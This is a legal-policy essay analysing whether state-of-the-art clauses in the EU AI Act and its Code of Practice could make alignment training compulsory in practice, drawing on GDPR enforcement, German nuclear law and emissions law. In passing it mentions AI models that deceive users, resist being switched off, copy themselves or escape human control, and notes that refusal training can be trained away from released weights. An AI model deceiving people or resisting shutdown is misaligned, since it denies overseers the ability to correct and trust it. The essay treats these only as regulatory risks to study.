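# State-of-the-art clauses in EU AI law as an indirect way to require alignment methods

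## The EU rules for the most capable models and the alignment methods at issue

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems and the models behind them. For the most capable models, it includes a state-of-the-art clause, a rule that requires the best technique available at the time without naming one. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 also uses the phrase "state of the art" in several places. Neither text requires any particular alignment method, meaning a technique intended to make a model's behaviour follow human intentions or values. It is unclear whether the wording could still make some of these methods compulsory once officials, standards bodies and the companies have settled what the state of the art is.

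### Which models and which companies

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The rules at issue concern models and apply to the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or commissions its development, and places it on the EU market. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers providers based outside the EU on the same terms as European ones.

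A general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A smaller group, the providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), has heavier duties.

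The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most powerful capabilities of such models. It significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread through the many products that depend on one model. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that the Code requires every such provider to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

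The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up training. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a quadrillion such operations a second, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

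The 10^25 threshold is a proxy that becomes outdated over time. In mid-2025 CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the category. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In their opening statement to *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to address the problem. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still uses 10^25. The number of providers matters for any standard based on what leading providers do, because ten companies can converge on a practice far more easily than a hundred.

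"High-risk" AI is a separate category that covers particular uses of AI, such as in education or migration. The rules for it take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model. Shortened from the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they are:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
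- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- to track, document and report serious incidents;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The evaluation duty is the only one on the list that contains the words "state of the art", which causes much of the later difficulty.

In these four lines, "assess and mitigate" could mean anything from writing a memorandum to rebuilding the training process, and the Code fills in the detail. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts drew it up. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and other specialists. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose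 AI Code of Practice* records. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, the one that bears on alignment, applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that follows it writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses each model's systemic risks before release, decides against criteria fixed in advance whether those risks are acceptable, adds mitigations where they are not, and reports all of this to the Commission.

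Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Article 55(2) lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. CSET mistakenly says that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which means that following a document counts as compliance unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, not to the Code. The Commission instead offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported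 that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of them probably do not make systemic-risk models, and the safety chapter is optional for those companies under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the chapter probably has practical force for only some of the 21. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, as TechInformed reported, called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either.

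Meta rejected the entire Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong direction (Kroet, 2025). The refusal matters more now. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and said it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks. Constantin adds that Meta had not announced whether it would release the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and that open release would exempt it from some documentation. Systemic-risk models do not get that exemption, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and Article 55 has no exemption for open models. If Muse Wonder belongs in the systemic-risk category, Meta has to find its own way to persuade the Commission that it complies.

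### The AI Office and the dates

The provider has to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties started into compliance.

During the year in between, the office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers these dialogues, but if they are not enough, it can now demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict the model's sale or have the provider withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is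 higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The office has only begun to use these powers, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. On 28 August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) noted that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. The Scientific Panel, whose 60 members advise the office, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

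### What alignment training does

Companies build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. This gives it most of its knowledge and skill but doesn't direct them towards what a user wants. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a much smaller amount of chosen material, such as sample conversations or ratings of its answers. Alignment, the attempt to make a model's behaviour follow human intentions or values, happens largely at this stage, but a company can also start earlier, for example by selecting the pre-training text.

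Given the question "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", a model fresh from pre-training may well continue with three more questions about carpets, because questions on web pages often come in lists. After alignment training, the same model produces instructions (blot, do not rub, use cold water) and perhaps a warning that bleach damages wool. The relevant knowledge was already in the model, and the training changed which text it produces when a person asks for help.

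The same kind of training can lead a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, which makes alignment relevant to systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists refusal training among the safety measures in the Code, alongside filtering, monitoring and staged access.

Refusal training is a training-time method: it changes the model itself, by altering its weights. An output filter works later, on the text that the model has already produced, and leaves the weights as they were. For a regulator this is more than a technical nicety. A company can add or replace a filter fairly quickly, whereas a change in training may mean repeating an expensive run, so a rule that demands a training-time method reaches much further into how the company makes its product. The two also fare differently once the weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put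 a filter between the model and every user, but anyone who downloads the weights can simply leave the filter out. (They can often train the refusals away too, with more effort.)

### The argument in four premises

The case that EU law already requires some alignment method, without naming it, depends on four premises. Each has its own way of failing.

1. **The duty to meet the state of the art reaches the mitigation of risk as well as its evaluation.** This is false if the phrase, on a proper reading, governs only how providers test their models.
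2. **Some alignment method meets that standard.** Weak evidence for every candidate, or deep disagreement among experts about which of them works, would defeat this.
3. **The provider has no equally good substitute.** A provider escapes here if it can show that another measure, such as a filter or restricted access, lowers the same risk by as much.
4. **An authority can make this finding count against other providers.** If each finding concerns one company and one model, and nothing carries it over to the next case, the premise fails.

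Conclusion: the method is required in practice.

A method is required in practice, or a de facto requirement, if no law prescribes it but a provider that omits it must either prove that an alternative is equally good or risk a sanction. Because the provider bears the burden of proof, an equally good alternative does not help if the provider cannot show that it is equally good. Common use is not enough to make a method a de facto requirement. Large developers fine-tune their chat models on feedback from people or other models, but they would do so without the AI Act, because a chatbot is hard to sell if it responds to questions with more questions instead of answers.

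In a hypothetical case, several leading companies adopt a training method that sharply reduces how often their models give useful help with dangerous pathogens, and they publish the results. Another provider relies on an output filter alone, and the AI Office asks why. If the provider can show that its filter stops as much of this help, the inquiry ends. If it cannot, the office still needs a legal basis for applying the state-of-the-art standard to mitigation, and then a way to hold the next company to the same conclusion. Official guidance is one option, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It also says that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so they may affect a company facing a fine much as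 binding rules would.

The premises may also hold for some providers and not others. Signatories have accepted the Code's language, which ties appropriate measures to the state of the art more broadly than Article 55 does but allows alternatives that work equally well. Meta is the one large American developer that refused to sign, so in its case the first premise has to rest on the Act alone. The argument could therefore succeed against Google or Anthropic and fail against Meta.

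## How state-of-the-art clauses have worked in other fields of law

State-of-the-art clauses are much older than the AI Act. German nuclear law contained a similar clause in the 1970s, and EU law now uses the phrase for machinery, medical devices, telecoms networks and personal data. These clauses have had quite different effects. In data security, regulators have used an open clause to all but require two particular techniques that the law doesn't mention. In industrial emissions law, a similar clause led to binding numerical limits, but plant operators can still choose their technique.

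### Why legislators leave the technique open

A law that names a technique becomes outdated when the technique does. Suppose a data protection statute of the mid-1990s had prescribed MD5, then a common algorithm for disguising stored passwords. Companies would have had to keep using it long after attackers could test billions of guesses a second on a single graphics card. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, the legal scholar Schmitz considers it obvious that legislators choose open wording because they want to leave room for improvements and because a fixed level of technology would soon be obsolete.

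The drawback is that someone else then has to decide what the wording requires. German courts faced this problem in the 1970s. In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The regional administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and the question went to the Federal Constitutional Court.

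The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It accepted that open terms shift work from the legislature to the agencies, and to the courts if someone sues. It reasoned that rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and make people less safe, and that some legal uncertainty is tolerable where the alternative is impractical rules or no rules. It also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Parliament still had to make the fundamental decisions, such as whether to permit nuclear power.

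The judgment has no authority over the AI Act, but it counters a common suspicion that regulators overstep their role when they derive specific demands from open wording. The legislature may have left the wording open for that purpose.

### The German three-step scale

The judges also compared three formulas that a legislature can choose from, and German lawyers have treated them as a scale ever since.

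"Generally accepted rules of technology" is the least demanding standard. An authority can fairly easily find out what most practitioners think, but the rule then lags behind the technology. "State of the art" does not require general recognition or practical confirmation, so it follows the technology more closely. The German Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that this makes the relevant facts harder for agencies and courts to establish. They may have to take sides in a dispute among engineers.

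The Atomic Energy Act uses the most demanding formula, "state of science and technology". KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, equates this formula with what is technically feasible at present. Schmitz, however, holds that the latest scientific knowledge counts even if nobody can yet put it into practice. The judgment supports Schmitz, because it requires the authorities to refuse the licence if science shows a precaution to be necessary and nobody can build it yet.

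In *State of the art* (2023), the German IT security association TeleTrusT applies the scale to computer security. Experts score each measure on how far specialists recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. A measure starts out as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules once it is widespread and standardised. If experts lose confidence in it, companies should stop using it.

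Three techniques show the steps:

- **Generally accepted rules:** password hashing, which means storing a scrambled version of each password from which nobody can directly recover the original. All modern systems for storing login details do this, according to TeleTrusT.
- **State of the art:** multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity besides the password. TeleTrusT puts it first in a list of state-of-the-art methods, though it is now so common that it may be on its way to the step below.
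- **State of science and technology:** encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, as it stood in early 2023. Researchers had designed candidate methods, but the American standards institute NIST was still working on the standards. It published the first three in August 2024, and the technique has been moving down the scale since.

Schmitz argues that the scale can also be used for EU law because it does not depend on any one field. EU legislation has no general definition of "state of the art", and in product safety the phrase has a less demanding meaning.

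### A milder meaning in product safety

The official guide to the EU's 2006 machinery directive sets three conditions for a solution to correspond to the state of the art, which KAN reproduces. The solution must use the most effective technical means, those means must be available at a reasonable cost given the price of such machines and the seriousness of the possible harm, and they must be generally available on the market. Manufacturers do not have to adopt solutions that are still in development. Cost is therefore part of this definition, whereas it does not affect where a technique falls on the German scale.

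The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, the phrase refers to what people in technology and medicine currently and generally accept as good practice. A note in the standard adds that this is not necessarily the most technologically advanced solution.

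The ISO definition differs considerably from the German middle step, which does not require general acceptance. For example, most insulin pumps might sound an alarm when a patient's blood sugar falls too low, while one manufacturer starts selling a pump that predicts the fall and prevents it. Under the German step, the new pump may already set the standard for everyone, since it works and is on the market. Under the ISO definition, the alarm remains good enough until doctors and engineers generally accept prediction as good practice.

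If only one AI company has adopted a training method, the method could bind competitors soon after publication under the stricter reading, while under the milder reading competitors could wait until the field had accepted it. The Code itself defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

### Data security: an open text and a burden of proof

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, has a state-of-the-art clause in Article 32. Organisations that process personal data must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure it. When choosing these measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people. The article gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples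 of measures that may be appropriate. It does not mention multi-factor authentication or password hashing.

An authority therefore has to judge both whether a technique is the state of the art and whether high costs justify departing from it. Schmitz treats the first question as purely objective, so the answer does not depend on the organisation's means. A village choir with forty addresses in a spreadsheet and a telephone company with twenty million customers face the same state of the art, but the choir can leave most of it out. Showing that a technique belongs to the state of the art is therefore not enough to show that a given organisation must use it.

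On 14 December 2023, in case C-340/21, the Court of Justice decided who has to prove whether security measures were appropriate after a data breach. Hackers had broken into the systems of the Bulgarian tax agency, and in 2019 the personal data of more than six million people appeared on the internet. One of the people affected sued for compensation. The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the security was inadequate, but that the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to process the data, must prove that its measures were appropriate. National judges had to examine the substance of the agency's measures instead of deferring to its choice. The Court also held that an expert report is not always necessary or always sufficient as proof.

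The case concerned damages, but the Court relied on the GDPR's general principle of accountability, which regulators apply too. In practice the ruling favours common techniques. A company that uses them can easily explain to a judge why its security was appropriate. A company that uses a different technique needs evidence that it suits the risk, and may have to produce that evidence just after an attack has succeeded. Article 55(2) of the AI Act puts a comparable burden on providers that rely on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard.

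### Multi-factor authentication, from advice to fines

Multi-factor authentication combines proofs from at least two of three categories: something a person knows, something they have, and something they are. A bank card with a PIN is an everyday example. This method protects against a very common attack, logging in with a stolen or guessed password.

In Britain, the regulator's demand for multi-factor authentication grew firmer from case to case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a British version of the GDPR with essentially the same Article 32, fined British Airways £20 million in October 2020 over a 2018 attack that exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. Multi-factor authentication was one of several measures that the ICO thought the airline could have used. It was central to a case in March 2025, when the ICO fined Advanced, a software supplier to the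 National Health Service, £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account that lacked the second factor. They took the data of 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 patients who received care there. Advanced was fined even though it had installed multi-factor authentication on many of its systems. In June 2025 the ICO fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million, partly because it had not made a second factor mandatory for its customers, which extended the expectation beyond staff and suppliers.

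The CNIL, the French data protection authority, began with advice. Its *Recommandation relative à l’authentification multifacteur*, adopted on 20 March 2025, recommends multi-factor authentication for sensitive data such as health records, for system administration, for remote logins to an employer's network and for work email. It leaves the choice to a risk analysis and notes that a second factor can have drawbacks, such as putting people off a service or leading a company to collect more personal data.

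A few weeks later, the CNIL became much stricter about databases that hold the data of several million people. According to Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026), it now requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who can reach such a database remotely, with inspections from 2026 and possible enforcement against companies that have not complied. In *New Security Measures for Large Databases* (2025), the law firm King & Spalding notes that the CNIL called these measures directives, and takes the word as a sign that they are binding. That probably overstates their formal status, because the binding rule is still Article 32, though the distinction may not matter much to a company deciding whether to buy the software.

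The largest fines came in January 2026, after an attacker reached data from 24 million subscriber contracts, including bank account numbers, at the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free in October 2024. The CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) reports fines of €27 million and €15 million. The authority found that the login procedure for the companies' remote-access network was not robust enough and that their systems for detecting abnormal behaviour did not work. Its announcement does not name multi-factor authentication, although the CNIL recommends it for remote staff logins. It is unclear how much of the €42 million was for the login, because the companies had also sent customers incomplete warnings and Free Mobile had kept old data too long. ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* lists a missing second factor on a data warehouse among the failings that led to the health data company's €5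 million fine.

In the Free case, the attack took place five months before the CNIL adopted its recommendation and about half a year before it issued the stricter instructions. The CNIL still judged the companies' security as it stood on the day of the attack. It could do so because the duty came from Article 32. The guidance made that duty easier to foresee, but companies that waited for it before acting had no protection.

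Some of the pressure came from private bodies. The June 2025 edition of TeleTrusT's guideline has no legal force, but auditors, purchasing departments and supervisory authorities frequently refer to it, according to *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) by the law firm Clyde & Co. A supplier without multi-factor authentication may therefore lose a contract long before a regulator acts. In 2023, TeleTrusT said that there is no single way to build a secure system, but on the same page it listed methods that every implementation must include, starting with multi-factor authentication.

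Companies still have some choice within the category. The CNIL accepts a code sent by text message as a second factor if the company has checked that it suits the risk, even though security agencies advise against it. A code sent by email does not count, because access to a mailbox does not prove possession of a particular device. The CNIL classes passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that replace the password, as robust against the main attacks, but a passkey stored only in software is not necessarily multi-factor. A company that relies on one may have good protection but still fall outside the named category, and it then has to argue that its method is as good.

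All this is based on a fairly small number of cases. French organisations reported 5,629 data breaches in 2024, and Data Protection Report counts four significant security fines in the two months around the start of 2026. The CNIL imposed 83 sanctions of any kind in 2025. It has probably never contacted most of the companies that don't use multi-factor authentication.

### Password hashing, where the demand became more exact

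Regulators' demands are more technically detailed for password hashing. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the password. An attacker who steals the strings can still guess passwords by hashing millions of likely ones and looking for matches. Two refinements make this much harder. A "salt" is a random value added to each password before hashing, which gives customers with the same password different strings and forces the attacker to attack each one separately. A deliberately slow algorithm makes every guess take longer, a protection that MD5 lacks because it is very fast.

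In November 2022 the CNIL fined the electricity company EDF €600,000, in part because its password storage breached Article 32. The fine also covered failings in marketing consent and in the handling of customers' requests, so the share for password storage is unknown. EDF hashed its passwords, but as late as July 2022 it still used MD5 for more than 25,800 accounts on one of its portals. For another 2.4 million accounts it had used a stronger algorithm but no salt. The CNIL found the breach even though the investigation began with complaints about customers' requests rather than a password leak, and nobody is known to have been harmed by the way EDF stored passwords.

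The ICO's guidance for online services tells companies not to store passwords in plain text and to use a suitable hashing algorithm or another mechanism that protects the passwords equally well. In practice, a company that stores passwords has little choice but to hash them, because no other technique is as widely accepted. The realistic alternative is to stop storing passwords, for instance by moving customers to passkeys.

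### Best available techniques: binding numbers, free choice of method

Industrial emissions law uses a related phrase, "best available techniques". Schmitz quotes the definition in the EU's 2010 directive. A technique is "best" if it is the most effective in achieving a high general level of environmental protection. It is "available" if it has been developed at a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. German emissions law uses both this phrase and "state of the art", and commentators there agree that the state of the art requires at least the best available technique.

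The procedure that follows sets this field apart. For each industry, the European Commission organises an exchange of information among member states, companies and environmental groups, and publishes a reference document on the techniques in use and what they achieve. It then adopts the central findings as a legally binding decision, which includes ranges of emission levels. The authority that issues a plant's permit normally has four years to set limits that keep the plant's emissions within the range. For the largest class of existing boilers that burn pulverised hard coal, the range for nitrogen oxides is 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas, as a yearly average. An operator can meet this with modified burners, ammonia injection, a catalyst or some combination of these. The directive does not allow limits to prescribe a particular technique, and it allows weaker limits where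 local conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators can leave the method open for emissions because they can measure the result. An instrument in the chimney records the nitrogen oxides, however the operator reduced them. The CNIL and the ICO can't directly measure how likely a company is to lose its customers' data next year, so they look for the techniques that usually keep data secure.

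A strict enough numerical limit can leave an operator with only one practical method, even though the law allows a choice. A large coal plant would struggle to reach the lower end of the range without a catalyst, and a 2024 amendment requires authorities to set the strictest limits that a plant can achieve.

### Three degrees of de facto requirement

The cases suggest that a technique can become a de facto requirement by degrees.

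In its weakest form, a state-of-the-art clause makes a technique an **expected default**. The authority assumes that a careful organisation will have considered the technique, and accepts a documented reason for leaving it out. Multi-factor authentication has this status in the CNIL's March 2025 recommendation. A small firm could conclude from its risk analysis that a second factor on a minor internal system isn't worth the trouble, and the CNIL would have little reason to object. An expected default alone is not a de facto requirement as defined here, because the organisation does not have to prove that it has an equivalent alternative.

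A stronger degree puts the **burden on whoever departs** from the method. The organisation may use something else, but it has to show that the substitute protects people equally well. In France, this burden now applies to remote access to a database of several million people. A company using software passkeys could argue that they protect people equally well, but after C-340/21 it would have to prove this itself. This degree matters most for alignment methods because it depends on the third premise of the argument, that there is no equally good substitute.

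At the far end, there is **no accepted alternative**, and the authority treats the absence of the technique as a breach. Salted hashing with a suitable algorithm has reached this point for organisations that store passwords. The legal text is as open as before, and the ICO's guidance mentions equivalent mechanisms, but a company that kept its passwords in plain text could not plausibly claim to have used one.

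How strongly a state-of-the-art clause requires a technique depends on the circumstances as well as on the technique. Article 32 of the GDPR ties the security duty to the risk, so multi-factor authentication is a default for one system and close to compulsory for a riskier one. An alignment method could likewise be optional for one model and hard to avoid for a riskier one.

### When open wording hardens

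Multi-factor authentication and salted hashing are both cheap and were widely used before the fines, which probably helped regulators to insist on them. Hashing software is free, and TeleTrusT observes that many applications already include multi-factor authentication as an option. Low cost matters legally because Article 32 lists cost among the factors to weigh, and a company can hardly argue that a setting it only has to switch on is too expensive. Advanced could not argue that a second factor was impractical when it had one on many of its own systems.

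Compliance is also easy to check. An inspector can try to log in, or ask which algorithm a database uses and get a one-word answer. When the CNIL fined Free Mobile and Free, it criticised both the login and the systems for detecting abnormal behaviour. It has turned the login into a specific demand, but its advice on monitoring largely leaves the company to work out which events to record and what counts as suspicious. Judging whether such a system is good enough takes expertise each time. Checking a change to how a company trains an AI model would be closer to checking the monitoring than the login.

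Finally, hardly anyone disputes that the techniques work. TeleTrusT cites a 2017 industry report that attributes 81 percent of data breaches to stolen or weak passwords, and concludes that any combination of factors is better than a password alone. The figure measures how common the problem is, not how well the remedy works. But few people have asked for more evidence, because it is easy to see why a thief who has only the password can't get in without the second factor.

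Two techniques from one field are weak evidence for a general rule, especially because regulators acted in both cases. A technique that met all four conditions but never became a requirement in practice would have left no fines to study. Frequent and visible harm may also matter as much as any property of the technique. With thousands of breaches a year, the CNIL and the ICO could repeatedly trace attacks back to a missing measure. The most serious risks of AI models have so far produced no comparable series of incidents.

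The conditions also favour mature techniques. By the time a measure is cheap, widespread and uncontroversial, it has usually moved most of the way down the German scale from the state of the art to the generally accepted rules. Regulators have so far used Article 32 mainly against companies that had fallen behind common practice, and much less to make companies adopt the newest techniques. The CNIL, for example, said that Free Mobile and Free had neglected "basic security measures".

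## What the AI Act itself requires to be state of the art

Article 32 of the GDPR applies the state of the art to the security measures themselves, so the CNIL and the ICO could cite it when a company omitted an obvious measure. The AI Act gives the AI Office less basis for doing the same, because for systemic-risk models it applies the state of the art to testing but not to the duty to reduce the risks that testing uncovers.

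This matters most for Meta and other companies that have not signed the Code, which binds only its signatories (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). If the AI Office wants one of these companies to use a better alignment method, it has to find a legal basis in the Act itself.

### The wording of Article 55(1)

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not the model or anything the provider does to it after the test. It fits a little awkwardly with "standardised", because a new test usually appears well before anyone has agreed on a standard way to run it.

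The same point requires providers to carry out adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Mitigation appears in the same sentence as the state of the art, but only as a purpose of the testing. A provider could therefore run excellent tests, satisfy point (a) in full, and then do very little about the results.

Point (b) then requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", but doesn't specify how well they must do it. Points (c) and (d) are somewhat more specific, requiring incident reports "without undue delay" and an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

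Point (b) is otherwise broad. It covers risks from a model's development, release and use, including the sources of those risks. If the source is the model's own tendency to deceive its users, a filter that catches some of the deceptive answers leaves that tendency in place. This wording supports reading the duty to include training methods, but it does not specify how good the training has to be.

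Testing a model's alignment, such as whether it deceives people or resists being switched off, is a form of model evaluation. Point (a) therefore already requires providers, Meta as much as Google, to use state-of-the-art protocols and tools for it. The dispute is about what a provider must do after a bad result.

### The same phrase in other articles

The consolidated Act of July 2026 uses the phrase "state of the art" in several other places. The texts are in the European Commission's *Article 8* and *Article 53*, and in *General-purpose AI models* and *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, two pages from Eduverse, a legal reference site for education technology.

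| Provision | What the state of the art applies to | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1) | All the requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management | "Generally acknowledged"; to be taken into account |
| Article 50(2) | Technical solutions for marking AI-generated content | "Generally acknowledged"; weighed with cost and technical feasibility |
| Article 51(3) | The thresholds for classifying a model as a systemic-risk model | None |
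| Article 53(1)(c) | Technologies for respecting copyright opt-outs | None |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Protocols and tools for evaluating systemic-risk models | "Standardised" |
| Article 55(1)(b) | The phrase does not appear | |

Article 8(1) is the comparison that most weakens the case for extending "state of the art" to mitigation under Article 55. This general clause opens its section and covers every requirement that follows, including the duty to manage and reduce risk. The legislator could have opened Article 55 with a similar clause but did not.

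Article 53(1)(c) supports the same conclusion. Copyright holders can reserve their rights by opting out of having their works copied for text and data mining, and model providers must identify and respect these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Here the phrase applies to tools that protect copyright holders, so the drafters evidently didn't mean it only for evaluation.

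Article 51(3) is a reason not to rely too heavily on such comparisons. It requires the Commission to update the thresholds, such as the 10^25 operations, so that they reflect the state of the art. There the phrase means roughly "how far the technology has come", not a standard of care for companies. If the drafters used it this loosely, its absence from a particular line may be less deliberate than it looks.

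The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, describe the "state of the art" in Article 50(2) as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that people in the field accept as good practice. It does not necessarily include experimental research. Providers need not use a solution that is not yet on the market, and cost can justify a weaker one in narrow cases, such as a navigation system built into a car. However, a provider cannot use its own lack of resources as a justification, because technical feasibility is an objective test.

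This definition is close to the undemanding meaning that the phrase has in product safety. The Commission took it from its 2025 request for technical standards on high-risk AI, and has now used it for two parts of the Act. The definition may not apply to Article 55, which omits the words "generally acknowledged". If it did, an alignment method described only in one promising paper from one laboratory would not qualify as state of the art.

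The guidelines also show that the Commission can interpret soft wording strictly. Article 50(2) lists the state of the art among several things to take into account, but under the guidelines providers must implement technically feasible solutions that "align with" the generally acknowledged state of the art. The guidelines are not binding, and they let providers choose among watermarks, metadata and other techniques. The Commission was also interpreting a phrase already in the article. Article 55(1)(b) does not mention the state of the art, so the Commission would have to introduce the phrase itself.

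### Where the Act mentions alignment

Recital 110 comes closest to naming misalignment as a risk. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They help to interpret the articles but are not binding, and the Court of Justice does not let them override an article's wording. Recital 110 says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models that copy themselves as a risk, and it includes a model's autonomy and the possibility of removing its guardrails among the factors that influence risk. The European Commission's summary of the Act gives models that "escape human control" as an example of systemic risk.

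A provider would therefore struggle to argue that misalignment falls outside its duty to assess and mitigate risks. But the recital identifies the danger without specifying how to mitigate it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a model that designs proteins, describes restricting access as a typical way to mitigate the risk of bioweapons under Article 55. A provider could limit such a model to vetted laboratories without changing its training. Restricting access is a less convincing way to mitigate loss of control, since a model that deceives people can also deceive vetted users.

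The word "alignment" also appears in Annex XI, which sets out the technical documentation that providers must keep and give to the AI Office on request. Under section 2, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, providers of systemic-risk models must describe in detail, "where applicable", their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Under section 1, all providers of general-purpose models not covered by the open-source exemption must document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for.

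The duty to document alignment training does not require providers to do any. They must describe it only "where applicable", so a provider that did no alignment training can leave it out and still have a complete file.

The documentation may matter indirectly. If the AI Office requests files from several providers, it can see which methods they use and why, and it will probably ask about alignment training if a company's file contains none. The office may also learn from one provider's test results that a method works very well, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it may be unable to show those results to other providers. A method known only from confidential files is a poor basis for a standard that other companies are supposed to meet.

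### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the state-of-the-art requirement in Article 55(1) applies only to how providers test their models. The legislator put the phrase in the first of the four points and left it out of the second, and a court should treat that omission as deliberate. Articles 8(1) and 53(1)(c) support this reading, because there the drafters did attach the phrase to protective measures.

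Legislators could also have changed the wording when the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, but the four points in the consolidated text are word for word the same as in the original version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. This is only weak evidence, since an article may stay the same simply because nobody proposed to reopen it.

The distinction between tests and remedies also makes sense as policy. When the legislator adopted the Act in 2024, it could reasonably require companies to use up-to-date tests without knowing which remedies would work. A company that tests well and chooses its own remedy at least produces results that others can check.

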